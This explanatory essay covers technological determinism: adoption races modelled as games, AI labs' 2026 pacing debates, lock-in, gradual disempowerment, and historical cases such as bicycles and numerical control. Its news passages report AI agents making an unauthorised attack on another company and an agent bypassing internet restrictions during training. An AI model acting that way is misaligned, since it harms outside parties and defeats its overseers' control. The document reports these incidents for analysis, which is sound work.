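| Stable result | Both adopt | Both abstain | Either of these |

In the third version, the result depends on how much the companies trust each other. If a company thinks its rival will abstain with probability *q*, abstaining is worth 3*q* on average, and adopting is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Abstaining is therefore better if *q* is more than one half. With the same technology and payoffs, two companies will both abstain if each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to abstain, but both will adopt if each puts the likelihood at 40 per cent.

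The technology affects these payoffs but doesn't fix them alone. A lone adopter may gain because the machine is faster or the weapon more accurate, but how much it gains also depends on who pays for accidents, what customers will accept, and whether the law lets it sell the product. Anyone who knows the payoffs in the original game can predict that both companies will adopt, but outcome determinism is false even there, because choosing different rules would change the result. Neither company can change the rules alone, but the two could do it together with an enforceable contract, or a government with authority over both could do it for them. Rival states have no such government above them, so a penalty is much harder for them to arrange.

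### What the game leaves out

The companies in the game meet only once. Suppose instead that after each round there is some chance of another, and that each company abstains until the other adopts, then adopts in every later round. A company that adopts first gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so adopting first is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one third. Rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can therefore restrain themselves without any government, as long as they can see what the other is doing and no single round gives the winner a permanent lead. AI developers may not meet either condition, because training is hard to observe from outside and some of them expect the first very powerful system to be decisive.

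The game also includes only the companies, and the best result for them may be bad for the public. If two manufacturers agreed not to install cheaper machinery, their customers would call it a cartel, and if two drug companies agreed not to use AI, patients might wait longer for cures.

Finally, the game assumes that the companies know the payoffs. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, a lone developer would die too, so building it would not dominate abstaining. Companies would then be racing because they had misjudged the payoffs, and better evidence could persuade them to stop even without new rules.

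### Anthropic withdraws a promise

AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing about this kind of game. In its original safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to abstain even if nobody else did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. That loss corresponds to the abstainer's payoff of 0 in the original game. An executive made the same argument more bluntly to TIME,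 saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case of their own, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation most like the original game. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in the version it issued that July.

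Conditional promises can get two companies out of the trap if each will abstain as long as the other does, and if each can check that the other is abstaining. But Anthropic's condition is hard to meet because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

Competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also said, when it announced the new policy, that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It said some of the safeguards might be impossible for any company acting alone, and cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company could not keep a promise to provide that protection even if it had no rivals.

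Some of Anthropic's experience also fits the original game badly. In 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse without waiting for others, at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one. Anthropic takes credit for this. The timing is consistent with its claim, but the other two companies may have had their own reasons. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses alone and careless ones take over, has not yet arisen.

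### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the leading developers together, but they did not ask anyone to pause.

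Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

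Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons, which were AI's growing role in developing better AI and an unauthorised attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

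Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, though he admitted that compliance would be hard to check.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Admitting evaluators lets rivals find out whether a company is being careful, without slowing that company down. In the version of the game where a lone adopter gets 2, this could be enough for both companies to abstain, since each would do so if it trusted the other. In the original game it would make no difference, because a company gets more by adopting even when it is certain its rival will abstain.

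Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but their endorsements committed them to little. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on one another and, to some extent, on regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had put its sale off for the year.

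Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If both governments believe winning is worth far more than mutual restraint, they are playing the original game, and neither can fine the other.

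Rivals have held back before when less was at stake. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California with Boeing's handling of the 737 Max. At Asilomar, biologists discussed the dangers of new DNA techniques, and the meeting did much to keep research from getting ahead of safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the plane's limitations, and people died in the crashes that followed. The biologists were competing mainly for discoveries, while Boeing was competing for sales. The contrast fits the model, in which restraint becomes harder as the lone adopter's gain increases, though two cases cannot establish a rule.

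### Companies that paused alone

Two AI companies have held back on their own, which no company would ever do in the original game. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

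OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, attributed that decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

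Neither company made these pauses conditional on its rivals, so competition doesn't rule out all unilateral restraint. But the payoffs were probably different from those in the original game. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers may face lawsuits and investigations, and few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions. The expected damage works like the fine. If it is greater than the gain from going ahead, a company will hold back whatever its rivals do.

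The August pauses lasted only weeks and affected only part of each company's work, so they can't show what would happen to a company that held back alone for years. Anthropic said it dropped its promise because of what would happen to such a company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily towards them. Amodei argued that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and so rejected the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A law could bind careless companies, which Anthropic's voluntary steps cannot do, but an American law would still leave developers in other countries free to continue.

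### The idle argument

Even if competition makes an outcome certain, it doesn't follow that one person's choice is pointless. Ancient philosophers called this inference the *idle argument*, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero set it out in *On Fate* in 44 BC. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

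The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this fatalism. He replied that some events are fated together. If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, the doctor's visit is as much a part of your fate as the recovery. In one of his examples, the athlete Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, but it would be absurd to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

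Mutual adoption also depends on both companies' choices. In the original game we can be sure that both will adopt, but a manager can't infer from this that both will adopt regardless of what she does. If she abstained, only the other company would adopt, and hers would get 0 instead of 1. We can be so confident that she will adopt only because her choice affects what her company gets.

The idle argument resembles the argument that adopting dominates. In both, someone considers each possible case and reaches the same conclusion every time. This reasoning works for the manager as long as the two companies choose separately and only once, because then the manager's choice doesn't affect what the other company does. The patient can't treat recovery as settled before he decides, because his choice affects whether he recovers.

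The manager's argument fails for the same reason once her choice can influence her rival's. If the other company will abstain only when she does, she can choose only between 3 for both and 1 for both, and can no longer get 4. Conditional promises, outside evaluators and repeated dealings can help create this dependence.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer who takes a job on a weapon may offer an excuse based on what other people would do rather than on fate. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who agrees to develop chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would otherwise do it. Glover took consequences seriously, so he could not dismiss the excuse. He thought it sometimes worked, but that people who used it often forgot the side effects of their actions,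 such as encouraging others.

Glover also attacked the idea that a contribution too small to notice does no harm. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals a different villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. He made an exception for cases in which nothing changes until the total crosses a threshold, as when a candidate wins an election by thousands of votes.

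In the original game, the excuse is partly true. If the other company will adopt anyway, the technology will be in use whatever the manager decides. She may be justified in adopting it to protect her company, but her decision still makes a difference. If only the other company adopts, it gets 4 and hers gets 0. If she adopts as well, each gets 1. Her company gains 1, her rival loses 3, and the total falls from 4 to 2.

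Her assumption about the other company may also be false. Suppose she decides first and the other company can see her choice. With the original payoffs, it will adopt if she abstains, because 4 is more than 3, so her assumption is true. With a fine of 1.5 for adopting, it will abstain. If a lone adopter gets only 2, it will do whatever she did. In that case, if she adopts because she thinks the other company would have adopted anyway, she causes it to adopt, which makes her assumption appear correct.

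The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is strongest when one person can replace another exactly, as when an employer will hire whichever of two equally good engineers accepts the job. Replacements are rarely that exact. Meta reportedly offered a single researcher more than a billion dollars, and an employer that does so evidently doesn't think the next applicant would do as well.

Critics accuse Anthropic of making the same excuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, interprets Amodei's January 2026 essay as committing the company to the race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. If this is right, Anthropic's position is a little awkward, because it believes that its first safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If its caution influences its rivals, its speed probably does too, so it can't assume that they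 would go just as fast without it. Anthropic could reply that rivals will copy a safeguard that is easy to adopt but not a delay that would set them back. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, because no leading developer has yet accepted a long delay on its own.

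## How dependence on a technology narrows later choices

Competition can explain why a company adopts a technology it would rather do without, but not why it often keeps the technology after the competition ends. Suppose a haulage firm buys lorries only because its rivals have them. Ten years later it has sold its horses, turned the stables into a garage and won customers too far away for a horse to reach in a day. Even if every rival closed, the firm could not easily go back to horses. People who say a technology is out of control often mean this kind of dependence, not the mere existence of the technology.

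### Means that reshape ends

Langdon Winner described such dependence in detail in *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977). A technology works only under certain conditions, and anyone who wants it to work has to supply them. Cars need fuel, repair shops and roads. The textile machines of the industrial revolution needed coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. The need to move these materials led to railways and steamships, which needed still more iron. Some needs did not exist before the technology, such as the need for donor hearts, which Winner notes arose only when surgeons learned to transplant them.

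Winner called this the *technological imperative*. The demand is conditional, in that people who want electricity and have chosen to get it from a grid must build enough power stations. He compared it to having a child, which commits the parents to many later decisions they can't foresee. So, unlike Ellul, he leaves people a real choice at the start. But hardly anyone will consider giving up electricity, so people stop mentioning the condition, and "we must build more power stations" begins to sound like a plain fact.

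Winner's other main idea is *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. American colleges wanted to know which applicants were well educated, and they used multiple-choice tests, which machines could mark cheaply. Schools then taught what the tests measured. By the 1970s officials feared that pupils were losing the ability to write, although nobody had decided that writing was unimportant. The test's managers could still have changed it, and they added an essay to the main test in 2005 but later dropped it.

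Winner thought reverse adaptation was strongest in large organisations. They buy their suppliers to avoid depending on a market, win over the agencies that regulate them, and advertise to create demand for what they make. Once they achieve their original purpose, they look for another. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle and missions to the planets, partly to keep its engineers and equipment together. Winner suggested that if a society thinks such an organisation is important, it will support any new purpose the organisation needs to survive, regardless of its merit.

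His own examples don't support this very well. Congress ended funding for one of them, a supersonic airliner, in 1971. Another was missiles for shooting down other missiles, and the government closed their only American base in 1976. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent a decade later. These organisations lost despite having many employees, contractors and friendly politicians.

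Winner also writes of a "system" that decides, seeks and suggests. He says he means the whole network, including the people in it, but this wording makes it hard to see who could have acted differently. NASA's managers wanted new missions, and members of Congress from Houston wanted to keep jobs there. Other members voted against them. Winner concedes that many technical changes are truly voluntary and offers to agree with any reader who sends him a list. His account supports the claim that integration gives many people good reasons to resist a change of course, but it doesn't show that they always succeed.

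### What the atomic bomb requires

Three years later, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) asked whether a technology can commit its users to a form of government. He separated two claims that people often confuse. A technology may *require* certain arrangements of power, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels, or it may only be *strongly compatible* with them. The arrangements may be internal, among the people who operate the technology, or external, in the surrounding society. Friedrich Engels argued that a cotton mill needs strict discipline even if the workers own it, which is a claim about an internal requirement. Supporters of solar power said that it suits a democratic society, which is a claim about external compatibility.

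Winner thought most technologies were flexible. A mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 helped reduce the number of California tomato growers from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, but he could easily imagine a similar machine, or the same machine in another setting, having very different effects.

Langdon Winner's clearest example of an inflexible technology was the atomic bomb. He argued that because it is so deadly, its operators need a rigid, centralised chain of command, whatever kind of government they serve. This requirement applies to the management of the bomb, not to the whole society, so a democracy can have one. But in his view, it must take care that the habits of nuclear command don't spread to the rest of public life.

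The objection is that a nuclear bomb can explode without a chain of command. People need one because they want the bomb never to explode without permission and always to be ready when a leader orders its use. Those aims conflict, and governments have balanced them differently. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The United States began fitting coded locks only in the 1960s, and British submarine crews can still fire their missiles without a code from London. Many procedures also require two officers to act together, which divides power at the bottom of the hierarchy instead of concentrating it at the top.

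Winner could reply that every nuclear state still has a hierarchy, and that none lets soldiers vote on a launch. That seems right. A state that has the bomb and doesn't want to set it off by accident has to rule out many arrangements, but it is not left with only one. Winner grants that no arrangement is absolutely required. A ship at sea, he observes, may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship in dock needs only a caretaker. Such a requirement lasts only while people use the technology for the purpose that creates it.

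His external example is weaker. He feared that if power stations ran on recycled plutonium, the danger of theft would push governments towards surveillance, secret informers and even martial law. France has used recycled plutonium in ordinary reactors since 1987 and guards the shipments heavily, but it is still a democracy.

### Early ignorance and late cost

Leach quotes Winner's remark, from the same 1980 essay, that choice is widest at the start. The historian Thomas Hughes developed a similar idea, which he called *technological momentum*. A young system mostly reflects what the people around it want. As it grows, it acquires factories, specialists, investors and laws, and the people who depend on these begin to adapt to the system.

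In a 1969 article Hughes described how this happened in the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. They later used their skills and equipment to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s BASF was part of IG Farben, which had invested heavily in synthetic petrol that cost far more than ordinary petrol. In December 1933 IG Farben accepted a guaranteed price for this petrol from the new Nazi government. Hughes argued that the firm's commitment to the process had helped draw it towards the regime.

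Hughes thought people could still change the direction of a mature system, despite its momentum, by putting pressure on several parts of it at once. He gave the example of American carmakers, who turned to more economical cars after 1970.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He cited a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

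Hughes would therefore tell a government to act early, while Collingridge warns that it may not know what to do. Collingridge's advice was to stop trying to predict everything and to prefer technologies that are easy to correct when people discover a mistake. This is sensible, but a city that keeps its options open by running buses may never get the benefits of an underground railway, which takes a commitment of many decades.

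Winner's book casts some doubt on the dilemma's premise that people don't know a technology's effects early on. He thought that many supposedly unforeseen effects, such as the rising noise of cities, were foreseeable, but that nobody had planned to prevent them. People half expect a new technology to do more than they intended, and they welcome this because many of the surprises are good. He called the result a *voluntary determinism*. Where he is right, people have the knowledge and power to act early but lack the will.

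Even after a society comes to depend on a technology, only some changes to it may be difficult. By the 1970s few societies could have given up the car, but governments began to remove lead from petrol, about fifty years after oil companies had started adding it. Drivers kept their cars, and refineries and carmakers made most of the necessary changes.

### A lead of four

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a technology can become very hard to replace even if it started out no better than its rival. This is called *lock-in*, a state in which past adoption makes changing course too costly, even for those who would have preferred another course. A version of his model with small numbers shows how this happens.

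Two incompatible video recorders, A and B, go on sale on the same day. Customers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer A or B. A customer gets 10 units of benefit from the recorder she prefers and 7 from the other. She also gets 1 unit for every earlier buyer of the recorder she chooses, because a popular recorder has more films and repair shops.

At first people buy what they like. If A has sold *a* machines and B has sold *b*, a customer who prefers B gets 10 + *b* from B and 7 + *a* from A. She chooses A if *a* − *b* is greater than 3. So once A is four ahead, everyone buys A, and each sale increases the lead. The table shows her options when B has sold six machines.

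| A's lead | What A is worth to her | What B is worth to her | Payment that would make her choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 16 | None |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | None, if she follows her taste in a tie |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | Just over 1 |
| 10 | 23 | 16 | Just over 7 |
| 40 | 53 | 16 | Just over 37 |

The lead changes by one with each customer, depending on who happens to come into the shop, until one machine is four ahead and wins. This takes 16 customers on average. Each machine starts with an equal chance of winning, but if the first customer prefers A, its chance rises to 5 in 8, and if the second does too, to 3 in 4. Even if 60 per cent of all customers prefer B, A will win about one time in six.

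Someone who studied only the two recorders could predict that one of them would take the whole market, but not which one. If A won, its victory might look inevitable twenty years later, and historians might look for the superior quality that explained it. Lock-in therefore supports the determinist's claim that some results are very hard to reverse, but it counts against the claim that the technology fixed the result in advance, because either recorder could have won.

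The model also quantifies Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose a government wants to rescue B by paying each new customer just enough to choose it. Customers who prefer A must be paid 6 more than those who prefer B, except when the lead is very small. Closing a lead of 10 costs a total of between 50 and 60. Closing a lead four times as large costs a little over 800, nearly fifteen times as much. Acting early is cheaper, but the government may not yet know that B is worth rescuing.

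People can be paid to give up a technology they depend on, but they can also sometimes agree to change together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty before the Civil War, and he says that the Union's victory helped to make one of them the standard. Most southern railways still kept a wider gauge until 1886, when the companies agreed on a date and their workers moved one rail inwards along some 11,500 miles of track in about two days. No company would have gained by changing alone. They managed it together because they could negotiate and all wanted to exchange traffic with the North.

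Lock-in in the model depends entirely on the bonus a product gets from its earlier buyers. Without it, people would go on buying whichever recorder they liked, and both would survive. If earlier buyers made a product *less* attractive, as crowds make a beach less attractive, the less popular one would gain customers. Economists also dispute how often an inferior technology has won. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, was better.

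### Can an organisation go back?

The philosopher Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, suggests that governments are so eager to regulate AI because it has an unusual potential for lock-in, which he defines as the ability of a few actors to force later generations onto a particular technological path. In Arthur's account, by contrast, lock-in results from customers' separate choices, without anyone forcing it. Héder sees this potential in AI because software costs almost nothing to copy, so an early design can spread very widely. He adds that AI goes further than other software because it can also be an autonomous agent.

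A firm that uses an accounting program still employs people who understand its finances and could go back to paper if they had to. If an AI agent does the accounts instead, the firm may let those people go. To go back, it would then need skills it no longer has, and it may struggle to hire anyone who has them if other firms have done the same.

Cheap copying can also weaken lock-in, though. If two agents both take instructions in plain English, a firm may be able to replace one with the other in a few days. It could then choose its supplier freely and still be unable to do without agents altogether. A rule that made it easy to change suppliers would help keep prices down, but the firm would still lack the accountants it needs to do the work without agents.

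Some organisations have reversed their decisions. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, although it kept the assistant. That year the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an automated telephone service. It withdrew the plan within weeks, after the staff union pointed out that calls were increasing.

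Both organisations were able to go back, but under easy conditions. They changed their minds quickly, while plenty of people still knew how to do the job, and the bank had a union to deal with. Reporters are also more likely to notice a public retreat than a firm that quietly carries on. A survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17 per cent to 42 per cent in 2025, but many of these projects had not got beyond a trial, so nobody had come to depend on them. A harder test would be an organisation that had relied on agents for twenty years and whose former staff had retired, but none exists yet.

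### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose the ability to go back. In its account, people as a whole could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

People influence these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions also serve people's interests in large part because they depend on people, which is easy to overlook. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. They say AI could remove this dependence.

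The process starts in the economy, where workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does most work more cheaply, competition will push firms to replace people. Income will go to whoever owns the AI, so ordinary people will have less to spend and companies will have less reason to make what those people want. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. People would then become less useful before machines could do the work, which would make replacing them more attractive.

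Next, the state begins to get its revenue from taxing AI instead of its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which have less reason to listen to their people. If AI also runs much of the police and the army, a government no longer has to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Surveillance may also let it stop a protest before it begins.

Culture changes in a similar way. Beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on among themselves, a harmful belief could spread without healthy people to transmit it.

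One institution could try to correct another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Rich companies could also use their money to influence the law and public opinion. So losing influence in one area would make it harder to defend influence in others.

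In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent, but say people can still prevent it. They propose measuring how much influence people have, limiting what AI systems may own, taxing AI revenue and making democratic procedures faster. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the more reason people have to evade it.

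The argument rests on plausible mechanisms rather than data. Its most doubtful step is the claim that a state that doesn't need its citizens will stop serving them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few democratic governments dare to neglect them. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and has remained a democracy. Rights that people won while they were needed seem able to survive long afterwards. But neither case is a full test, because pensioners have working children who vote, and Norway still needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and police officers.

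### The missing resistance

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection. He accepts that scenarios like this one improve on stories of a sudden AI takeover, because they take society seriously. But he thinks they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposing kind, in which a loss of influence provokes people to organise and win some of it back. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic because they treat the public as onlookers.

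A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose people begin with 100 units of influence and lose 5 per cent of what remains each year. After twenty years they have about 36. If they also recover one fifth of their shortfall from the original 100 each year, their influence settles at 80, where they lose 4 units a year and win back 4. A forecast that omits the recovery will predict a collapse instead of a moderate decline.

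Jedlička expects the opposition to include workers, who may strike, and people who feel that a machine is limiting their freedom, who may rebel against it. Others may defend the technology because they have become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their jobs, and the two groups may come into conflict. He also doubts that the process would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. European labour law and social security, for example, might absorb a loss of jobs that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

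The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, and they devote a section to whether institutions can correct one another. They argue that resistance will weaken as employers, police forces and armies stop needing people. In the calculation, weaker resistance would shrink the yearly recovery. If that recovery fell from a fifth to a hundredth, influence would settle at about 17 instead of 80. The two papers differ mainly on whether people will resist strongly enough while they still have the means.

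Jedlička's historical examples don't settle this. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent in troops and the machines spread. Jedlička says the effect of such revolts was often short-lived. That may understate how long the effect of the Swing Riots lasted. In those riots, in the early 1830s, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, and Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale.

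Jedlička's best recent example is the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who won a contract that restricts how studios may use AI. The writers could win because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the same strike to fail once studios could produce scripts without writers, whereas Jedlička would expect people to foresee this and act before it happened. He adds that a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could prove false by provoking resistance that the forecast didn't account for. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and he allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before any revolt.

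## One technology, different outcomes

Jedlička expects European labour law to absorb job losses that might cause turmoil elsewhere. Researchers can test predictions like his by comparing places. If a capability determines its own effects, places with the same capability should end up alike. The unused wheel in ancient Mexico and the bans on human cloning are weak tests, because a determinist can say that those societies never really adopted the technology. Comparing people who did adopt a technology is more informative.

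Different outcomes in two places are evidence against technological determinism only if both places had much the same technology for long enough for it to affect them. Similar outcomes don't prove determinism either, since countries copy each other and face many of the same pressures.

### The bicycle that was two machines

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach they called the *social construction of technology*. They argued that historians should not explain a design's success by saying it worked better, because people often disagree about what "working" means.

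Pinch and Bijker's main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s the fashionable model in Britain was the penny-farthing, with pedals fixed to a front wheel that could be 1.5 metres high. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took some courage to ride. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous, because it could throw its rider over the handlebars, and impractical in a long skirt. Pinch and Bijker used the term *interpretative flexibility* to describe how the same object could be, in effect, a different machine for different groups. Inventors responded to the complaints with many rival designs, including tricycles and bicycles with the small wheel in front. By Pinch and Bijker's dating, the low "safety" bicycle, with a chain driving the back wheel, took from 1879 to 1898 to become the standard.

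Pinch and Bijker used the air-filled tyre to show how such disputes end. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres, until riders who used them began to win. Racers then saw the tyre as a solution to a problem they did care about, how to go faster. Pinch and Bijker used the term *closure* for the point when the groups stop arguing and accept one design.

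Critics complain that this account neglects technical constraints. When the pedals are fixed to the wheel, each turn moves the bicycle forward by one wheel circumference. That is about 4.4 metres for a wheel 1.4 metres across, but only 2.2 metres for a wheel half that size. A fast bicycle therefore needed a large wheel, regardless of what people thought of it. A chain removes this constraint, because a front cog with twice as many teeth as the back one makes a small wheel turn twice for each turn of the pedals. But early chains were unreliable, and Hans Renold patented a much better one only in 1880, so wanting a safer bicycle had not been enough before then.

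Pinch and Bijker could reply that engineers improve the parts customers care about. That is partly true, but cyclists' wishes can't be the whole explanation, because Renold's business made chains for textile machines. The bicycle is also an awkward example for anyone who thinks outcomes stay open, since after two decades of argument people in most countries were riding much the same machine.

### Who programs the machine tool?

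In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied a choice between two ways of automating the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. American engineers had both options after the Second World War. In *record-playback*, the machine recorded its movements on tape while a skilled machinist made the first part by hand, and then repeated them. In *numerical control*, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape as numbers. Record-playback needed a machinist's skill for every new part, while numerical control was supposed to make that skill unnecessary.

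The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control, which MIT demonstrated in 1952. The Air Force then paid for more than a hundred numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories. Record-playback never sold well. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because it moved decisions from the shop floor, where unions were strong, to the office. He thought record-playback would have suited many ordinary workshops better, since numerical control was expensive and hard to program.

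Technical limits offer a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Record-playback could copy only what a machinist could do by hand, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that were very hard to cut that way. Changing a part could also mean recording it again. The Air Force might therefore have chosen numerical control even if no machinist had joined a union. Noble's explanation is more plausible for simple parts, which either method could make. Comparing firms with and without unions could help separate the motives. If managers mainly wanted to weaken unions, firms without unions should have been more willing to try record-playback.

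Noble's best evidence against determinism comes from how factories used numerical control after it had prevailed. Managers in many American factories did not let machinists change the programs, although machinists often had to step in when a program went wrong. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, machinists routinely edited the programs. Both arrangements used numerical control, so the equipment did not determine who directed the work. As a single case, Kongsberg shows that its arrangement was possible, but not that it would survive everywhere.

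### Industrial robots in two countries

The recording method survived in many early paint-spraying robots, which workers taught by guiding the arm through the job once. Robots also allow a much larger comparison than Noble's, covering hundreds of local labour markets in the United States and Germany.

Researchers in both countries define an industrial robot as a machine that works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for a different task. Robots displace workers from the tasks they take over, but they also make goods cheaper, which can increase demand for other work. Economists can't determine from theory alone which effect will be larger.

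Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated the balance for the United States between 1990 and 2007. They had robot figures for each industry but not for each area, so they predicted each area's exposure. For each of 19 industries, they multiplied the growth in robots per worker by the industry's earlier share of local jobs, and then added the results. Suppose carmakers install 20 robots for every thousand of their workers and other industries install none. A town with 30 per cent of its workers in car factories has a predicted exposure of 6 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 5 per cent has an exposure of 1.

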